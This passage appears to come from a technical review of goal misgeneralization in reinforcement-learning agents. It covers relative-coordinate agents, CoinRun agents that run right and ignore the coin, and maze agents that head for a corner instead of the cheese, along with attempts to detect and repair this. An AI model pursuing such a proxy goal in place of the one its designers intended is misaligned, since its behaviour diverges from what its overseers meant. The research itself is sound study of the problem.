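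The experiment compares five agents to separate the effect of the coordinates from that of the network. Two use a simple fully connected network, which reads the objects as one long list in a fixed order, and two use a transformer, which treats the objects as a set and relates them to one another through attention. In each pair, one agent receives world-frame coordinates and the other receives ORCA. (The transformer with ORCA is called ORBiT.) The fifth agent is a convolutional network that takes pixels as input. All five trained for 40 million frames per game, with five runs each. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

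The scores below are human-normalized, so 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human reference player. Each is an interquartile mean over 13 games, which averages only the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers.

| Network | Input | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Pixels | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Simple | World frame | 0.62 | not given |
| Simple | Relative to player | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
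| Transformer | World frame | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Transformer (ORBiT) | Relative to player | 1.10 | 1.04 to 1.16 |

Relative coordinates helped the simple network by 0.15 and the transformer by 0.56. With world-frame coordinates, both networks did worse than the pixel agent, even though they received exact object positions and the pixel agent had to detect the objects from images.

The average scores for individual games show where the larger gain came from:

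| Game | Transformer, world | Transformer, relative | Simple, world | Simple, relative | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,226 | 1,265 | 2,800 |
| Boxing | −11 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 217 | 2,449 | 2,399 | 3,643 | 3,907 |
| Gopher | 2,866 | 7,985 | 2,611 | 6,808 | 1,149 |
| Pong | 18 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Amidar | 105 | 195 | 255 | 347 | 578 |

The world-frame transformer failed at Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, which the simple network learned from the same coordinates. Part of the gain of 0.56 therefore reflects an unusually weak baseline. The transformer represents each object separately, so with world-frame input it has to combine an object's entry with the player's to compute the displacement between them. With ORCA, each entry already contains that displacement. Derstroff and colleagues also took the training settings from earlier work without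 tuning them, and other settings might suit the world-frame transformer better.

Derstroff and colleagues use Asterix to explain their idea, but relative coordinates barely helped the simple network in that game. This may be because the network has separate weights for each slot in its list of objects, so what it learns about a cauldron in one slot doesn't carry over to a cauldron in another. The transformer uses the same weights for every object.

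Relative coordinates raised the transformer's average in 11 of the 13 games, all but Pong and Kangaroo. In Kangaroo, one exceptional run accounts for the world-frame agent's lead. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, but the simple network scored 18 with the same relative input. The pixel agent had a much lower overall score than ORBiT but a higher average in eight of the 13 games, though some of the differences were small. ORBiT was ahead in four, by a wide margin in Asterix and Gopher.

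### Shifted pictures and altered games

To measure robustness, Derstroff and colleagues compare an agent's return in an altered game, r_var, with its return in the original, r_org. If r_min is the lowest possible return, the retained performance is

ρ = (r_var − r_min) / (r_org − r_min).

The lowest possible return in Pong is −21. The world-frame transformer averaged 18 in the original game and −15 when the picture was shifted, so it retained (−15 + 21) / (18 + 21), or about 15 percent, of its return above that minimum. Because retention is measured against each agent's own original score, the same transformer retained 100 percent in Boxing, where it lost with a score of −11 both before and after the boxers swapped starting positions.

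The shifted-picture test trims a random part of the screen's empty border, which moves the game's contents without cutting any off. For agents that receive object lists, the test adds the same offset to all coordinates. The test is possible in only 10 of the 13 games because the other three fill the screen. The HackAtari test uses one variant of each of 10 games. None of the agents had trained on these changes.

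| Agent | Loss, shifted picture | Loss, HackAtari |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Simple, world frame | 44% | 62% |
| Simple, relative | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, world frame | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative (ORBiT) | about 1% | 4% |

The proof shows that a shift can't affect the relative agents, so their small losses in the first column are chance variation between test games. The other three agents' losses show how much ordinary training made their policies depend on screen position. The pixel agent lost the most, since convolutional networks can still depend on position. Relative coordinates don't protect against every rearrangement of the input. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the order of the objects, both simple networks lost 85 to 93 percent, and neither transformer was affected.

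The HackAtari column needs a different explanation, since few of its variants simply move objects. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road, and the variant stops all the cars. The world-frame transformer's score fell from 31 to 8 and the simple world-frame network's from 31 to 0, while the relative agents and the pixel agent all still scored 32. The proof doesn't predict this, because stopping the cars doesn't shift the scene. The relative agents may have learned a rule about the cars near the chicken that works whether or not the cars are moving.

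The Frostbite variant, which rearranges the ice floes the agent jumps between, comes closer to a test of position. The pixel agent's score fell from 285 to 46 and the simple world-frame network's from 516 to 32, but ORBiT's fell only from 261 to 215. In Kangaroo, however, a random starting position made little difference to the world-frame agents, possibly because they had already visited most of those places in training.

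The relative agents also failed in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214, the simple relative network's from 3,643 to 241, and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466. ORBiT's overall loss of 4 percent hardly reflects this drop because it is based on the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest quarter of results.

When the opponent in Pong was made invisible, the two world-frame agents' scores fell from 18 to −20 and −19, while both relative agents kept their scores. The relative input included the opponent's displacement, so these agents could still have learned the old shortcut, and Derstroff and colleagues don't explain why they avoided it. Their pixel agent also kept its score of 17, but the pixel agent in the 2024 work on concept bottlenecks could no longer catch the ball once the opponent was hidden. Whether an agent learns this shortcut apparently depends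 on more than its input.

Relative coordinates removed a weakness that world-frame lists had introduced into object-based agents. But the pixel agent lost only 7 percent overall on HackAtari, so object-based agents with relative coordinates weren't much more robust than the pixel agent on these variants.

### Which anchor? The Tag experiment

The Atari games don't show whether any anchor would work, so Derstroff and colleagues built a simple game called Tag. The player chases a target in a 10-by-10-unit square arena. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in type, and two landmarks stay fixed. The player controls its own speed and steering, and catches the target by coming within one unit of it. The target partly steers away from the player and partly moves at random. After each catch, the target and distractors reappear at random places more than three units from the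 player.

Objects in Tag have headings, so here ORCA rotates the scene as well as shifting it. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents for 3 million steps with different anchors, using five runs per anchor, and counted catches in 500 steps. The table gives interquartile means, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Frame | Transformer | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.9) | 5.6 (1.6 to 7.4) |
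| Anchored to player | 22.4 (21.9 to 22.9) | 21.6 (18.1 to 22.0) |
| Anchored to target | 20.7 (16.7 to 21.6) | 10.3 (0.9 to 14.7) |
| Anchored to a distractor | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Anchored to a landmark | 1.4 (0.7 to 1.8) | 5.4 (3.8 to 12.5) |

In Tag, the simple network did almost as well as the transformer when object positions were measured from the player, so the improvement doesn't depend on the transformer.

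In the landmark frame, the observation stays the same when the whole scene moves or turns, because the landmark moves and turns with it. This frame is just as invariant as the player's frame, and the same proof covers both. Yet neither network did better with it than in the world frame, so this invariance can't be the source of the learning gain.

In Tag, the walls and landmarks stay in place throughout training while the player and target move among them. A landmark frame therefore has the same drawback as the world frame, because the input changes with the player's location. In the player's frame, a target three units ahead has the same position anywhere in the arena, and only fixed objects such as the landmarks change position. The proof doesn't cover this kind of reuse because the landmarks don't move with the player, so the observations aren't identical.

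In any of these frames, a network can work out where the target is relative to the player by comparing their two entries, so the gain doesn't come from extra information either. When the player or target is the anchor, one entry gives this relative position directly. When a distractor is the anchor, its turns and movements change every other object's coordinates, even while the player and target keep the same relation to each other. This would explain why that frame did even worse than the world frame.

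The shifted-picture test and the learning gain depend on different properties. An agent that measures positions from a landmark would pass the test perfectly, but its input would still show where it is in the arena, so it could still learn "go to the corner". Passing the test shows only that the policy doesn't depend on where the designer put the origin.

The player-anchored transformer apparently relied little on its location. When Derstroff and colleagues removed both landmarks after training, it still made 21.9 catches, although its input no longer showed its position in the arena. It made 21.9 catches with no distractors and 22.5 with ten.

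Tag has two limits as evidence about positional shortcuts. The player's frame both shifts and rotates the coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes. The target also appears all over the arena during training, so an agent can't find it by learning a fixed place or direction. The results show that a good anchor makes the right rule easier to learn, but not that an agent would choose that rule over an equally rewarding shortcut.

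### Foosball

In table football, or Foosball, each side controls four rods that slide and spin, so the agent must set eight continuous movements at once. In *Learning to Play Foosball*, Moos, Derstroff and colleagues (2024) built a simulator and trained agents on tasks ranging from blocking shots without an opponent to playing against copies of themselves. Derstroff and colleagues adapted this simulator for the full game. Because the agent controls eleven figures, no single one is an obvious reference point, so they measured object positions from the ball.

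They trained ORBiT, the world-frame transformer and a simple network for about 6.6 billion steps each. During training they varied which rods were in play to give the agents a wide range of situations. They made five runs of each agent and played every run of one agent against every run of the other, for 50,000 goals per pairing.

| Pairing | Goals for the first | Goals for the second |
|---|---|---|
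| ORBiT against world-frame transformer | 49,927 | 73 |
| ORBiT against simple network | 49,670 | 330 |
| Simple network against world-frame transformer | 46,105 | 3,895 |

Derstroff and colleagues believe that ORBiT is the first agent to learn the full game from scratch by playing against itself. But the change of frame achieved less than the scores suggest. Only in the first pairing do the agents differ in their coordinates alone, and the loser was a poor player that also lost heavily to the simple network. The simple network received the positions and speeds of the rods' joints instead of a list of player figures, so ORBiT's win over it combines the effects of the frame, the network and the object list. A simple network with ball-relative coordinates would have helped to separate these effects, but Derstroff and colleagues didn't train one for Foosball.

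They treat relative coordinates as an existing idea, citing *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shang, Espeholt and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that anchoring observations to the acting agent works well when several agents learn together. This precedent is looser than it sounds, because the 2021 paper trained teams in a football video game where every player received the same map of the whole pitch with its own position marked, which is a world-frame input. Shang and colleagues used "agent-centric" to mean that each player's network could draw on its teammates' networks through attention and that, as an extra task, it predicted the player's next location on the map.

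Only the teams with attention beat a strong trained opponent. Predicting each player's own location also worked better than predicting everyone's at once. Both results support organizing the computation around individual agents, but neither tests a change of coordinates. The concept-bottleneck agents of 2024, which use horizontal and vertical distances between objects, are a closer precedent for ORCA.

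### Graphs and imperfect detectors

ORCA needs a person to choose the anchor for each game, and the Tag results show how much can depend on that choice. Graph networks can represent relative positions without an anchor by treating each object as a node and attaching the displacement pᵢ − pⱼ to the link between objects i and j. These displacements also stay the same when the whole scene shifts.

Derstroff and colleagues object that a graph network requires more design decisions and that its number of links grows with the square of the number of objects. ORCA adds only a subtraction in front of an existing network. It also keeps the displacement between any two objects, since (pᵢ − pₐ) − (pⱼ − pₐ) = pᵢ − pⱼ. But a transformer's attention also compares every pair of objects, so ORBiT's computation grows quadratically too. And an agent anchored to a distractor could in principle recover every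 displacement, yet it learned almost nothing. A graph network would receive those displacements directly. Derstroff and colleagues didn't train one, so it remains unknown whether it could match ORBiT without a hand-picked anchor.

All these experiments also assume perfect knowledge of where the objects are. In Atari, software reads the positions from the game's memory. A camera-based detector would sometimes miss an object. If it briefly lost the anchor, such as the player, a world-frame agent would lack only that object's position, but a relative agent would have no origin from which to measure the others.

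## CoinRun: an agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin

In the video game CoinRun, unlike in Tag, an agent can do well by always moving in the same direction. The player's character runs and jumps past saws, patrolling enemies and chasms to reach a coin. The character starts at the far left of every level and the coin is at the far right, so an agent that keeps going right earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin.

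### What the levels vary and what they hold fixed

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle new levels. At the time, researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, which can't show whether an agent has learned a general skill or memorized the levels. An algorithm generates each CoinRun level from a number called a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin, which also ends the level. The level ends without reward if the character touches an obstacle or 1,000 steps pass.

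The 2018 study trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply that came to about 2 million levels during training. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels without further learning. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs, for a small convolutional network and a deeper one based on IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
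|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks completed almost every level they had trained on but only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network needed several thousand training levels to close most of this gap.

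CoinRun later became the first game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with algorithm-generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built the set because Atari agents repeatedly encounter nearly identical situations, which makes it hard to tell whether they have learned a skill or roughly memorized a route. Across the 16 games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

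In CoinRun, the level-generation algorithm varies the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates, the positions and types of obstacles, and the graphics. The character always starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is always at the right end. Training and test levels come from the same algorithm, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs right could both score 98 percent on new levels.

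Running right doesn't require good vision. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out to find what score is trivially achievable in each game. On this basis, they set CoinRun's minimum at 5 points out of 10, which corresponds to completing half the levels without seeing them.

The 2018 study also included a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins across the level and sometimes requires the agent to retrace its steps. A policy that only runs right would do badly there. Agents learned this game, but they needed a network with memory, and their training hadn't fully converged after 2 billion steps.

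### The view already follows the agent

CoinRun agents already have an agent-centred view. In the 2018 version, each observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the agent. *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation for the later code, lists a center_agent setting that is on by default. Turning it off shows the whole level. EnvPool's *Procgen* page gives the same default for its faster way of running the games. Langosco and colleagues built their altered games on Procgen and don't list this setting among their changes, so their agents presumably had the centred view too.

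As in Simple Zelda, centring the picture on the agent hides its location but not which way is right, so the agent can still learn a direction proxy such as "keep going right". It can also learn a location proxy, because the wall at the end of the level comes into view as the agent approaches.

Rotating the view, which helped in Simple Zelda, makes little sense in a game with gravity. Mirroring half the training levels would make "always go right" fail, but an agent without memory might then have no way to tell which direction to take when it can't see the coin. The coin is often out of sight because the centred view shows only part of the level. In ordinary CoinRun, going right is correct in that situation, and becomes a mistake only when the agent can see the coin and runs past it.

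*ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn a series of tasks, includes a version of CoinRun with centring turned off. Its other versions change backgrounds and graphics. None of these versions moves the coin, so they don't test what the agent is pursuing.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, using PPO and a network based on IMPALA but without memory. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

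The shortcut can succeed more easily in this test than in the Simple Zelda test, where the key moved to the opposite side of the room. A randomly placed coin in CoinRun still lies between the start and the end wall, so an agent that runs right will pass it in every level it survives and will often touch it by accident. The success rate therefore means little without an estimate of how many coins an agent would collect if it ignored them.

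Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. For comparison, a simple program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels.

With so many test levels, a gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance. But the simple program can't see obstacles, so the trained agent could have gained its lead just by surviving longer. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation. They also describe a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

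Making the coin invisible gives a better comparison, because it hides only the coin and leaves the agent able to avoid obstacles. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents and tested each on 1,000 games. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests they collected coins only by accident.

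Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate implied, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Seeing the coin may therefore have influenced these agents somewhat, but they still usually ran past it.

### What a few varied levels change

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels (2,000 in a training set of 100,000) greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

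This effect is larger than the reward at stake would suggest. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin completes 98 percent of ordinary levels and, like the agent of Armstrong and colleagues, 59 percent of levels with a randomly placed coin. If one level in 50 has a randomly placed coin, ignoring it lowers overall success by 0.02 × 39 points, or about 0.8 percentage points. By the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a policy that follows the shortcut can survive training when the loss is this small, but in CoinRun it mostly didn't.

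One possible reason is that levels where the agent misses the coin take up a lot of training time. A good agent finishes a level in 50 to 500 steps, while an agent that has run past the coin may stand at the end wall until the time limit of 1,000 steps. Levels with random coins could then make up much more than 2 percent of the steps the agent learns from.

Shah and colleagues spread the coins over one end of the level in all training games, rather than placing a few coins anywhere. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. During training, these agents saw coins only at about 80, 90 and 100 percent of the way along, because the positions were 10 percent of the level's length apart.

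The centred view probably helps here. A coin just ahead of the agent looks much the same near the end of the level as in the middle, so a rule learned in one place can work in the other. The agent only needs some training levels in which it misses the reward if it runs past the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, where the shortcut was a place instead of a direction, agents kept relying on location until the goal's position varied over quite a large area.

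These repairs depend on the designer knowing that the coin's position should vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that looks for useful levels automatically by favouring those with high regret, the difference between the reward the best possible policy would get and the reward the current policy gets. If a few levels have the coin in an unusual place, an agent that ignores coins has high regret there, so the method trains on those levels more often. It reduced goal misgeneralization in maze tasks. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward instead can fail when some levels offer little reward to any policy, because those levels can be selected without revealing anything about the agent's goal. Both methods can find a level with a misplaced coin only if the level generator can produce one.

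### The actor and the critic learn different shortcuts

PPO, like A2C, trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of future reward (the critic). In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and the critic shared their convolutional layers but learned different shortcuts.

Across 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Saliency maps of the critic also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

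An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), gave a different impression. It analysed an agent that failed only about 1 in 200 CoinRun levels, and found that its critic used coins, enemies and obstacles. The two studies examined different agents, so they don't strictly conflict. But in ordinary levels the coin is always next to the end wall, so it is hard to tell how much the coin and the wall each contribute. Langosco and colleagues separated the two more clearly by adding and removing the coin at the same stage of a level.

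If the actor had the same goal as the critic, it would stay at the end wall, where the estimated value is highest. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, just before the wall, then fell as the agent moved away. The actor had therefore learned to move right as a proxy for getting the coin, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

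This experiment also ruled out another explanation of the original result, that the agent ran to the end of every level because it was heading for a tall wall that faces left. If the wall were its goal, the agent would have stopped there or turned back.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the split to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. The two also have different tasks. The critic has to estimate how far away the end of the level is, and the wall is a useful clue. Distance matters because each step of delay in these experiments multiplies the value of a reward by 0.999, so a coin 200 steps away is worth 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent, of a coin within reach. The actor only has to choose the next move, and moving right is nearly always correct.

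The disagreement had no consequences in training because the agent could not get past the wall, so the critic never rated a step beyond it poorly. After training, the actor chooses its moves without using the critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one. For the same reason, researchers can't reliably predict what an agent will do from the situations its critic rates highly.

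### Asking for help in the wrong place

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could notice that the coin was in an unusual place and ask for help before running past it. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and a second on levels with randomly placed coins. The first then played 1,000 random-coin levels and could ask the second to choose its next move.

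In the first set of experiments, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed that it was unsure what to do. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty, and with each one the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual inputs. Given the raw pictures, it barely improved on the uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did better when given the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well, and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random requests work well because more of them come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

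To see how much better a method could do, two controllers were trained directly on the random-coin levels to decide when to ask for help. One, which received the raw images, asked 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal features, asked 6.1 percent of the time when a coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were. Far more coins were collected with either controller than with any of the earlier methods.

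Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the second controller may have relied on ledges only because they were easier to use than a weak representation of the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same features would have tested this more directly. If their conclusion is right, monitoring the agent's uncertainty can't reveal a misplaced coin, because a level with the coin in the middle looks ordinary to the agent until it reaches the end.

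### Learning the goal without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues used another approach, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, to repair the failure without rewards from the altered levels. Their agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations bring a reward. It then explored 50 altered levels, where the coins were placed randomly. It mostly moved right and recorded its first 50 steps in each level. From these recordings, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

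An agent trained to maximize the average of the two functions collected the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels. In another version, a person could choose the correct function by looking at one picture representing each. After another 100,000 steps of training with the coin function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. It sometimes turned back for coins that the ordinary agent had left behind.

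Armstrong and colleagues call this last result a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beats a simple program that always goes right by 16.20 points, while the ordinary agent beats it by 3.63. The share of levels in which the agent collected the coin rose from about 59 to 72 percent, so ACE still failed in more than a quarter of them. Since the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily tell how much of the gain comes from the two reward functions and how much from extra practice on the altered levels.

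More recent work has mostly shifted from fixing CoinRun to predicting how agents will generalize. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains a program to predict from an agent's network weights how well the agent will do in new environments, including new CoinRun levels, and uses the predictions to improve training. If the coin is at the far right in all of those levels, an agent that ignores coins and runs right can do as well as one that seeks them, so the program may rate both equally.

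*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the way an agent was trained predicts which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. The study covers more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in more than 250 such environments. It focuses particularly on agents trained in several stages with different goals, which the CoinRun experiments don't cover.

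### Did the training specify a goal?

A natural objection to the CoinRun experiment is that the agent did nothing wrong. In every training level, it got the coin by reaching the end. The designers may have intended the coin as the goal, but nothing in the agent's training favoured that goal over reaching the end, so it seems unfair to move the coin and call the result a failure.

Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They say that CoinRun underspecifies the link between situations and rewards, which makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable unless the algorithm's inductive biases happen to favour the intended goal. But the reward contained no error, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. Shah and colleagues distinguish this problem from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits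 a mistake in the reward. Checking the reward for mistakes would have found none, and testing the agent on new levels from the same generator would have given an excellent score.

Shah and colleagues also show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains evidence for the right one. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test games of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned them points. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

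CoinRun agents needed very little evidence to learn the right goal, which supports the objection in this case. In practice, though, it is hard to know what evidence to provide. Shah and colleagues note that every training environment keeps many features fixed, and that designers can't easily anticipate which will later change. They also caution that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. CoinRun is a partial exception, because its designers had fixed the coin at the far right years earlier for unrelated reasons, and Langosco and colleagues changed only the test.

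## Maze: an agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese

Langosco and colleagues found that agents can learn to go to a particular place, not only in a particular direction as in CoinRun. They used Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The original game generates a new maze for each level and puts the cheese at a random spot, but they put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as in CoinRun. When tested in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the agents ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

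### The whole maze in a fixed picture

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later analysed these agents and described their input in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Every maze fits on a 25-by-25 grid, with padding if the maze is smaller. The agent receives the whole grid as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. The image doesn't move with the mouse, so this is a world-frame observation, unlike the centred view in CoinRun.

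As in the corner task on the empty grid, such a picture makes a location proxy easy to learn, because the agent can find its way to the corner without looking at the cheese. The agent still has to solve the maze, because an agent that only moved up and right would soon get stuck. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and the route to the corner often leads away from it for a while.

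Centring the picture on the mouse probably wouldn't remove this shortcut if the outer walls stayed in view, since they would still show where the corner is. The mouse also always starts at the bottom left, so the corner is always up and to the right of the start. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues report a centred version, so the experiment shows that agents learn a location proxy from a world-frame picture, but not how much the frame contributes. In some test mazes, the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so "go to the corner" only approximates what it learned.

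### Widening the region

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the upper right corner, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares. A 5 by 5 region covers 4 percent of the grid, and a 16 by 16 region covers 41 percent. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

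Mini and colleagues measured this trend. The agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2 didn't pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 squares nearest the corner. Mini and colleagues tested the agent trained with size 5 in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside those squares and the route to it split off from the route to the corner, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Since it had to leave the route to the corner to do this, these successes are better evidence of pursuing the goal than coins that a CoinRun agent touches on its way to the wall.

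The corner still mattered for agents trained with much larger regions. For each size from 3 to 15, Mini and colleagues fitted a model that predicts from three distances whether the agent will reach the cheese. In all 13 models, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner, even after accounting for the cheese's distance from the point where the routes split. The coefficient was −1.94 at size 3 and −1.73 at size 15, with no clear trend in between. Each model used only about 550 mazes, and Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the magnitude of such coefficients, but the consistent sign suggests that the corner had some influence at every size.

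Langosco and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the proxy persisted once it had become imperfect. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there will usually miss cheese placed in a 5 by 5 region. But an agent can do well in training with a mixed rule of heading for the corner and turning towards the cheese once it is close. The two routes will often be the same for most of the way, and at the same discount of 0.999 per step as in CoinRun, wasting ten steps lowers the value of the reward by only 1 percent. The mixed rule does badly only when the cheese is far from the corner, which never happens in training.

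### Simple policies first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They treat training as a trade-off between a policy's complexity and its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ. A policy counts as simpler, with a lower λ, when a larger volume of nearby network weights performs almost as well.

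After n training episodes, an idealized learner favours the policies with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret. The first term grows faster than the second, so a policy with lower regret wins in the end. Early in training, a simpler policy can win despite its higher regret. If the simple policy has δG more regret and its rival has δλ more complexity, the learner switches when

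n / log n = δλ / δG.

The less the proxy hurts performance, the smaller δG is and the later the switch comes. Halving δG doubles the value that n / log n has to reach. A proxy that fails only slightly, or only in a few levels, can therefore last through a long training run.

Elliott and colleagues tested this on an 11 by 11 grid without interior walls. The mouse started anywhere. In the run they use as their main illustration, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent went through three stages:

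- It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top left, taking the cheese if it was on the way.
- It went straight to the cheese.

In the first stage, the agent followed a direction proxy, which can reach the corner because the grid has no interior walls. It did this even though the cheese was usually not in the corner. At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicts.

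The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how it relates to ordinary gradient training is still an open problem. In every run, the estimate of λ drifted down during the third stage although the agent's behaviour hardly changed, so the estimate reflects how the network encodes a policy as well as what the policy does.

Training an agent on the right goal may not completely erase one it learned earlier. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then a different one. Afterwards, the agents still valued the colour or shape of the first object, even when the second object didn't share it. The study covers visual features, so it is unclear whether a preference for a place would also last.

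### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent trained with the 5 by 5 region, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. They first asked what determines its choice at the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time. A model with three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time:

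- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese.

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when each distance was short. Removing the distance to the corner cut the model's accuracy to 75.9 percent, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one point. Both the cheese and the corner influence the choice. The third distance, measured in a straight line, should be irrelevant to an agent that takes the shortest path, since only the number of steps affects its reward. But the two distances from the split are closely correlated (0.89), and Mini and colleagues are less confident that the straight-line distance has an effect of its own.

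Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. Each convolutional layer produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly preserve the layout of the picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in total. They inspected these channels by eye and picked out 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

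To check these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information. The contrast was weaker when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent with the cheese in a random place and 0.88 percent with it in the same place, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 percent for randomly chosen channels.

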